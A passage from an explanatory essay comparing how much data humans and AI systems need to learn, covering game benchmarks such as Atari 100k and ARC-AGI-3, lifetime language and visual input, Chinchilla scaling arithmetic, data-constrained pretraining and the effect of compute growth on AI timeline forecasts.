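The same report found a strong relationship between an entry's score and the amount of computation used to train it. The best early entries went over their text hundreds of times, much like those in the Slowrun, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text. They also added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher model, which provides some of the feedback that a fixed text lacks.

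A model with near-human grammar scores may still learn in a very different order from a child. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) describes a study by Chang and colleagues that compared language models with children. Babies first learn words that matter in their lives, such as "mommy" and "bottle", while language models first learn the most frequent words, such as "on" and "his", which children pick up much later.

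The models also learn much less about the world those words describe. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people, GPT-BERT scored below 60 percent even with the larger budget, and guessing would score 50. A child who had heard the same number of words would know that a ball rolls off a sloping table, presumably from seeing it happen, but the model has to learn this from text.

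## How fast people and machines learn unfamiliar games

Researchers can compare a person's experience with a machine's more easily in a video game than in a child's everyday life. Both can play the same game, the game keeps score, and researchers can count frames or actions for either. But they can't make the players start with the same knowledge, and results have changed a great deal in experiments that altered what prior knowledge a player could use.

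### From weeks of play to two hours

*Learning to Play* recounts that researchers had tested AI on chess and Go for decades before a simple neural network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen in 2013. By 2015 this method, DQN, trained on about 39 days of play per game. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, used far more experience. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, about 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for an estimated 13,300 years before it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. According to the LessWrong essay that gives these totals in years, a person can become competitive in well under a year of play. Cotra's estimate of AlphaStar's experience is much higher, at about 10,000 lifetimes of 32 years each,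 whereas 13,300 years is about 400 such lifetimes.

These totals may be much higher than the programs needed, because extra data was easy to generate. The Atari 100k test limits a program to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The program holds each action for four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames per game, one five-hundredth of DQN's total. At 60 frames a second, that is a little under two hours of play, about as long as the human tester practised.

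To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers convert each result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A program scores 0 if it plays at random and 1 if it matches the human score. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across the 26 games, and beat the human score on 15 of them.

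A few very high scores can greatly raise the mean, which makes the program look more than twice as good as a person. A program falls only one point short of the human on a game it can't play at all, but it may finish ten points ahead on a game in which it never misses the ball. EfficientZero V2's scores add up to about 63. The 11 games in which it didn't beat the human contribute at most 11 of those points, so it must have averaged at least about 3.5 on the other 15. In an extreme case, a program could score 0.9 on 25 games and 41 on the last one, giving it a mean of 2.44 even though it lost to the human on all but one game.

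The median is a better summary, and it suggests that on a typical Atari game the program learns about as much from two hours of play as the tester did, or slightly more. The program still does badly on some games that require a lot of exploration before the first reward. Agent57, an earlier program that rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the full Atari set, but it played each one for far more than two hours.

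### Practising inside a model

EfficientZero V2 is a model-based agent. One part of its network compresses the screen into an internal description, and another predicts how each action will change that description and what reward will follow. Before each move, the agent picks several candidate actions, simulates what each would lead to, drops the less promising ones and uses its remaining simulations on the rest. It then trains its network to favor the actions with the best simulated results. It also uses its improved model to reassess which actions would have been best in old frames, so it can learn something new from the same frame several times. These simulations and reassessments take extra computation but no extra play.

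Dreamer-v3 did poorly in the Animal-AI arena but was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned part of Minecraft without playing it. From 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, it learned to predict how the picture changes when a player moves the mouse or presses a key, and then it practised only inside its own predictions. When tested in the real game, it found diamonds and did substantially better than earlier agents that had learned from 100 times as much data. The model that makes these predictions also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the player's keys and mouse. By human standards, 2,500 hours is still a lot of data, equal to more than a year of full-time work.

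Researchers disagree about whether imagined practice should count as experience. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in a reply to the LessWrong essay that the amount of imagined practice matters. His example is AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He adds that a person playing chess in their head barely takes in anything else, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience.

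Another participant suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible, but if it were true, two hours of human play would also include far more than two hours of practice. Either way, imagined practice reduces the data needed, which helps an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but it is weaker evidence that the program learns as efficiently as a person.

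### Hiding what people already know

People starting a new platform game assume that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much these assumptions help by removing the cues that trigger them. According to the LessWrong essay, they replaced meaningful pictures with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, and covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. They also made objects that worked the same way look different, and turned the game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downwards.

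Several of these changes individually slowed people substantially. When the researchers hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, people's finishing time rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising what worked.

The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity reward on a smaller, related game. Hiding what objects were, or what a player could do with them, made little difference to the agent, because it started without that knowledge. It learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike, so it had been relying on their similar appearance.

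The experiment is strong evidence that people learn ordinary games quickly because of what they already know. People took more than ten times as long on the same underlying game when they couldn't use that knowledge. Some of the extra time may have been because the altered game was harder to see. The agent's results are only partial evidence against this explanation, since the agent played a different game. The experiment also doesn't show how fast people would learn with no prior knowledge, because even in the hardest version they could see, steer a character and expect objects to persist.

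Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a machine human-like assumptions about games. Their agent, EMPA, starts by assuming that a game consists of objects, that some of them pursue goals, and that they affect one another in regular ways. It works out the rules of each game as a short program, then uses the program to simulate the game and plan its actions. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play.

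This shows that human-like prior knowledge, combined with known methods of learning and planning, can be enough to learn games as fast as people do when the games fit the assumptions. It doesn't show how much of the speed came from the assumptions alone, because EMPA also explored and planned in ways that suited them.

A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so we can't learn from it why deep networks need so much data. Another replied that if an ordinary learning method can match people once it has the right prior knowledge, much of the human advantage probably doesn't come from the learning method. That seems right for these games, but Tsividis and colleagues wrote EMPA's prior knowledge by hand, while a deep network usually has to learn it from data.

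### Scoring first attempts in ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough prior knowledge or practice can produce almost any level of skill. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise.

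Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which described its latest test of this idea in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The test is a set of small, turn-based games that the Foundation's studio designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

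Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up, the baseline on hard levels is better than a typical player's performance.

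The score for a level is:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. (The paper's text puts the maximum at 115 percent, but squaring 1.15 gives 132 percent.) Later levels count for more, with the fifth having five times the weight of the first. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 percent. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing early levels quickly can't make up for leaving later ones unfinished.

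Thinking between moves does not lower an agent's score under this rule. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, but by then the agent could earn at most 4 percent for that level.

### From 0.5 percent to near the top of the scale

The Foundation tests companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games that it keeps hidden. Scores on these games rose very quickly in 2026, but they also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

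| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from a single news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The report also mentions plans for ARC-AGI-4, which would test whether AI can invent new ideas.

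ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses older parts of a long session. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons between companies.

The dispute over memory had begun in July. The news site The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with that harness. Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

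Memory seems to explain most of the difference for Astra too. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning, while its Standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under, and a low Standard score may reflect poor note-taking as much as slow learning.

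Astra also needed little experience of each game. With the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve.

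Astra took few actions but used a lot of computation. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain used on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

### Learning, prior knowledge or both

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But the test counts experience only from the first move, so it leaves out a person's years of ordinary life and a model's pretraining. The scoring rule doesn't adjust for these differences, whereas Chollet's definition would give more credit to whichever learner started with less.

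The Foundation tries to control for prior knowledge by designing the games to rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things act on purpose. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Models therefore can't use their knowledge of facts, but they can still benefit from having practised on similar puzzles.

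Such practice may have affected the two earlier ARC tests, which used static puzzles. In its reasoning on one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. A company could similarly generate huge numbers of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. Keeping the test games hidden and making them different from the public ones reduces the benefit of such training but can't rule it out.

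The visual format may have given people an advantage as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the semi-private games, averaged 29 steps per level in the text versions, compared with 47 for people. The text versions couldn't copy the spatial puzzles exactly, and text suits a language model better than a person. Even so, people no longer had the lead once the pictures were removed, much as they became slower in Dubey and colleagues' altered game.

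Changing how a model works on a game can help as much as changing the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. EMPA works in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 percent on the public games without this harness and 95 percent with it. The model's parameters were the same both times, so they already contained the knowledge it needed, but it hadn't been using that knowledge well.

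The improvement is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Zeng and colleagues reported the result themselves, and the 25 public games are easier than the hidden ones. They also reran any game on which the model scored below 80, with the model set to reason harder, and kept the better result, whereas each person's score came from their first attempt.

ARC-AGI-3 requires some learning. A player can't know a new game's hidden rules in advance, and Astra's notes show it recording rules and updating its plans as it played. But the benchmark tests only quick learning by players who already know a lot, and people who finished a game typically took about eight minutes. It doesn't measure how well a model would learn a job over several months. ARC Prize says Astra's result doesn't show human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

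The Foundation already collects data that could help separate learning from skilled play. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions a player who knew all the rules would need, and compares this with people's best first attempts. The difference is roughly the number of actions people used to learn how the game works. The same calculation for a model would show how much experience it needed to learn the rules, though a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would still have an advantage.

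## How large the gap in data is and what explains it

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count what people and models had learned before their first move. Language is the easiest part of that earlier experience to count.

### Words in a lifetime

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates how many words people take in by different ages. A child surrounded by talk hears up to a million words a month, while a child who hears little language gets about 100,000. A keen reader who finishes two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. (A token is slightly shorter than a word, which makes little difference at this scale.)

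| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little language | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| 20-year-old who hears little language and doesn't read | 30 million |
| 20-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion |

By these figures, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, was trained on about 2,500 times as much language as a very literate young adult has taken in, and 170,000 times as much as a five-year-old who hears little speech. Cotra gives a smaller figure for GPT-3, about 100 lifetimes of language, but in effect assumes that a person reads three words a second for 32 years without a break.

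The gap has grown since 2023 because companies have trained on more text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person takes in 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million over 18 years of 16-hour days. He estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion would be 100,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion would be a million times. The low end is easier to check because Meta reported 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, while many companies keep their totals secret. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up trying to build models that learn from less data, also says people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

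These ratios compare how much data each learner received, which may differ from how much each needed to reach the same level, the quantity that matters for sample efficiency. A leading model's training data covers law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which is more than any person knows. For grammar alone, the BabyLM entries got close to human scores with 100 million words, so the gap there is small or absent. But Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. As of 2023, he saw no such ability in models trained on a human amount of text. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens. A gap of at least a thousandfold therefore looks real for learning new tasks from instructions, although Frank warns that researchers usually give children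 simpler tests with more help.

### What the senses add

Children also have rich sensory experience, which Frank lists as one possible explanation for the gap. Seeing and handling a ball gives the word "ball" a meaning that a language model has to infer from other words.

In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much visual data a child receives by age four. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. The total is 57 times the size of a text collection of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes per token.

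LeCun's rate of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre per second is probably too high. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres, which is 10 bits per fibre. A child's two eyes also see much the same scene, so it might be fairer to count them as supplying 1.2 eyes' worth of data.

| | LeCun's estimate | Corrected estimate |
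|---|---|---|
| Bits per fibre per second | 80 | 10 |
| Eyes counted | 2 | 1.2 |
| Visual data by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 86 terabytes |
| Text for comparison | 10 trillion tokens, 20 terabytes | 40 trillion tokens, 80 terabytes |
| Visual data ÷ text | 57 | 1.1 |

By age 12, the corrected total reaches about 300 terabytes, or four times the size of the text. Text also compresses well. If each token carries only about 4 bits of information, the 12-year-old has had about 15 times as much data as the model. By either measure, a child's visual input is within roughly one order of magnitude of a large text collection in 2026.

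This would remove most of the gap if learning required a certain number of bits, but an hour of looking at the same room sends billions of bits to the brain and may teach a child very little. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Spread over 105,000 waking hours, 100 billion tokens is about 260 a second. The corrected optic nerve figure is equivalent to 750,000 two-byte tokens a second, nearly 3,000 times as many. The counts differ this much because nobody knows how much of what the eyes send is useful for learning.

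People born blind are a better test of whether visual data matters. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain. Yet he and Patel both note that blind people are as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that depend on sight. Byrnes says much the same of deafblind people, who miss even more data. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

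This is a strong argument against counting bits, but a weaker one against Frank's idea. A blind child still picks up a ball, drops it and hears people talk about it. Touch and movement may be enough to connect words with the world, even though they carry far less data than sight. Byrnes also points out that if we count a child's vision, we should count the images and video that models train on, which would raise the machine's total.

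Frank also suggests that children learn language through conversation, often with adults who simplify what they say and respond to what the child does. He cites the training of language models on human feedback, which made them much better at conversation. But companies do this after training the model on trillions of tokens, so the improvement isn't evidence that conversation reduces the amount of text a learner needs.

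### What a genome can carry

The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which limits the comparison some people make between evolution and pretraining. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a whole byte for each DNA letter, but two bits are enough.) Only 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins, and it has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. A model with five trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for a leading model, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, over 13,000 times the size of the genome.

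People must therefore inherit something more compact, such as Zador's wiring rules or Patel's learning settings and loss functions (the measures of error that learning reduces). The researcher Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions matter more than the settings. An animal's loss functions would include drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for company, which determine what it pays attention to and learns from.

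A very small inherited rule can save a lot of data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles this kind of inheritance. A model was first trained on 160 million tokens of patterns from simulated grids, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. It then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. Training first on the grids also helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. A program that generates such grids would fit in a tiny fraction of a genome.

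But a saving of 1.6 times is far smaller than one of 100,000 times. We can't work out from the size of the genome how much data the inherited rules save. No one has measured that saving for a human child, because no one can raise a child without the inherited rules.

### Twenty hours of driving practice

Patel compares the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the data self-driving cars have needed. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances take 6.7 million and 333 million hours.

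| Hours counted for the teenager | Waymo ÷ teenager | Tesla ÷ teenager |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Practice plus 16 years of waking life | 72 | 3,600 |

Patel thinks the gap is still at least three or four orders of magnitude after including the teenager's earlier life. Tesla's total is consistent with that estimate, but Waymo's is less than two orders of magnitude above the teenager's.

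However, neither company's mileage measures how much data its software needed. The cars could already drive when they covered many of these miles, and a company doesn't have to train on every mile. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would widen the gap. The standard is different too, because a driverless car has to deal safely with rare events that a new driver may not meet for years, and collecting examples of them takes many miles.

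Byrnes agrees that it's unfair to ignore the teenager's earlier life, but argues that machines would lose a fair comparison too. Suppose a general learning program spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. He thinks no existing program could drive well after that, because if such an easy method worked, companies would already have used it.

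Others reply that nobody has tried this with a large enough network, and that such a network might not fit on a car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, about 3,000 times that number. If larger networks need less data, the car's limited memory could explain part of the gap.

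### How much data a larger model would save

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how model size and data affect loss in 2022. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with a formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they went on to train:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data.

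We can use this to calculate how much data an unlimited number of parameters would save. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model gets less data. The loss is lowest when a 1 percent increase in parameters would help exactly as much as a 1 percent increase in data, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point, the parameter term is β/α times as large as the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) before the loss is as high as it was. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

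(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives a factor of 8.5. Patel rounds this to about 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, because their advantage is a factor of thousands or millions.

The published constants contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β too much. Their constants are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which lower the saving to 7.1. (Another check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), supports the original advice on how to divide computation between parameters and data.)

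The formula also assumes that parameters and data affect the loss independently, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found experimentally that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the Chinchilla law predicts. They raise the sum of the parameter and data terms to a power k, which they estimate at 0.31 to 0.45. The derivation still works because k affects the loss the same way before and after the change, so it cancels out.

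| Constants | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, another team's training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel is therefore right that the exact constants don't matter much. If α and β were equal, both would have to be about 0.06 for unlimited parameters to cut the data needed by a factor of 100,000. A brain also has a finite number of parameters, 20 times Patel's five trillion if each of its 10^14 synapses counts as one. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model 20 times larger would need about a quarter of the data.

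The calculation assumes that the model starts with the best balance of parameters and data, about 20 tokens per parameter. Companies often train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run, and Kim and colleagues mention ratios as high as 2,000. Having too few parameters limits such a model much more, and giving it unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 160. So size could explain about two orders of magnitude of the gap for a small, heavily trained model, but less than one for a leading model with the proportions Patel assumes.

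A person is also far outside the range of the experiments, with 200 million words for 10^14 synapses, or 0.000002 words per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because their losses were unusually high. Models in that range did worse than the formula predicts, so the formula may overestimate how much extra size alone can help.

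The calculation also compares models at the same loss on text, and language models have been better than people at predicting the next token since at least 2022. By that measure, a person who has taken in 200 million words is still behind a leading model. People are better at learning new skills and ideas, which loss measures only indirectly. The formula can therefore estimate the most data that larger models could save with the same training method, but it can't give a separate curve for people.

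### Learning from limited text

AI labs had little reason to find out how much data their models needed, because new text was plentiful and nearly free, and training on it takes no more computation than training on old text again. Patel notes that a company can also afford to train a very inefficient learner because it can spread the cost over billions of uses.

That is changing because, by the estimates Kim and colleagues cite, pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the amount of web text grows by 3 percent. Investors have noticed too, and Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million, as Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) confirms. The company is considering replacements for gradient descent.

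The simplest way to train a model on less data is to repeat the data. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, but that further passes soon added little (cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026). With too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

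Kim and colleagues found that much of this problem came from poor settings. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a person's childhood. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They increased weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one, and with this stronger weight decay, performance kept improving as models got larger.

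Averaging the predictions of several models helped even more. Three models of 300 million parameters each, averaged together, did better than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because each model happens to learn different useful features of the same text. The group did best when each model memorised somewhat more than would be good for a model used alone.

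An apparently better type of model can also owe its advantage to these settings. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, had seemed to learn more from limited text than ordinary ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this with the usual weight decay, getting losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figures are upper limits, so the ordinary model may not really be ahead.)

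Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on both intact text and text with some words hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. They also report that accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45 to 55 percent. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because the lower score is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Most of these experiments are much smaller than the training runs of leading models. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving in data from a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, but they were trained on only 100 million tokens. One method has worked at a larger scale. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues trained a model to write a new document on the same theme as an existing one, then added its output to the training text. Models with three and six billion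 parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, got up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

Kim and colleagues estimate that their methods together reduce the data needed by a factor of 5.17, and Q Labs reports a factor of 10. Kim and colleagues' figure already includes the saving from unlimited parameters, so we can't multiply the two. Even a tenfold saving would make 200 million tokens only as useful as 2 billion, still 10,000 times less than the 20 trillion at the low end of the gap. Prior knowledge, sensory experience and the huge range of knowledge in a leading model would have to account for the rest, and nobody has found a way to divide it among them.

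### Learning one more skill

A pretrained model has already learned language and basic facts about the world, so it is fairer to compare the data it needs for one more skill with what an educated adult needs. Patel thinks the gap is still very large. He argues that an experienced programmer can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill. The companies that supply this work advertise jobs as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, but a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

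Patel sees the same gap in robotics. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work.

Dupoux and colleagues also think the gap is large, because a model learns essentially nothing once a company releases it. If its surroundings change, engineers have to collect new data and train it again, whereas a child keeps learning from whatever happens. Byrnes also thinks the brain learns from much less data than any existing deep learning method, although he accepts that the comparison is hard to make precise.

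People who think the gap is small point to in-context learning. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, or pick up a new notation from a single example. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this view, since Astra worked out the rules of new games in fewer actions than people took. But a model loses what it learned this way when the session ends, unless it kept notes. The games also took people only minutes, while a profession takes years to learn.

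Companies' spending on experts doesn't measure how many examples a model needs. Companies want models that work reliably for millions of customers, which takes more examples than reaching a beginner's level, and they may buy more than they need because the data is worth so much to them. Kim and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements. They continued pretraining an existing model on mathematical text, and with repeated passes and averaging, 4 billion tokens gave better results than the usual method got from 73 billion, so most of the data in the usual method was unnecessary. But 4 billion tokens is still about 40,000 books of the length Frank assumes, far more than any mathematics student reads.

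## What the comparisons do to AI timelines

The computation that AI companies can put into training has been growing so fast that a tenfold error in estimating how much AI needs may shift a forecast by only a year or two. Even a 100,000-fold gap in data may therefore not shift it by decades.

### How many years an order of magnitude is worth

If effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of g each year, a change of n orders of magnitude in the compute that AI needs moves the date by

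n / log₁₀(g) years

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, both expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Later figures from Epoch AI give 10.7 times a year. The last column of the table shows the year in which effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP, the middle of Cotra's range, starting from the 10^23 or so FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

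| Growth per year | Tenfold change | Thousandfold change | Reaches 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 1.0 years | 2.9 years | 2032 |

The first row is probably closer to what Cotra expected than the second. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply 1.3 doublings a year, or growth of about 2.5 times a year, which reproduces her median of about 2050. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, and Crox also gives 2.5 for that model. Alexander uses 3.6 again as Epoch's figure for the growth of physical compute alone, so he may have put it in the wrong place.

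Faster growth makes the uncertainty about the brain matter less. Going from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top raises the training requirement by about seven orders of magnitude under Cotra's formula. That adds 18 years to the timeline at the slowest growth rate in the table and 7 years at the fastest.

This holds only while the growth lasts. Crox thinks physical compute can keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, because the data centres for a new generation of models would then cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars, so he assumes that growth slows gradually from 2025. If effective compute fell back to growing 2.5 times a year, every further factor of a thousand would take seven and a half years again. Underestimating the compute AI needs could therefore make a forecast too early by much more than an equally large overestimate would make it too late.

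### Why Cotra's median was late

Alexander thinks Cotra's forecast of spending and hardware prices was close, and that she went wrong mainly on algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch's figure is 200 percent. At her rate, it would have taken until around 2037 to build a model as good as GPT-3 with a hundredth of the computation, compared with 2024 at Epoch's rate.

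The study of image classifiers she relied on implied progress of 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The study measured how little compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and by then researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains.

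By Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between expected and actual growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If Cotra instead expected growth of 2.5 times a year, algorithms account for a little over half, and physical compute also grew much faster than she expected.

Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox's own account is more complicated, because he made two changes:

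| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

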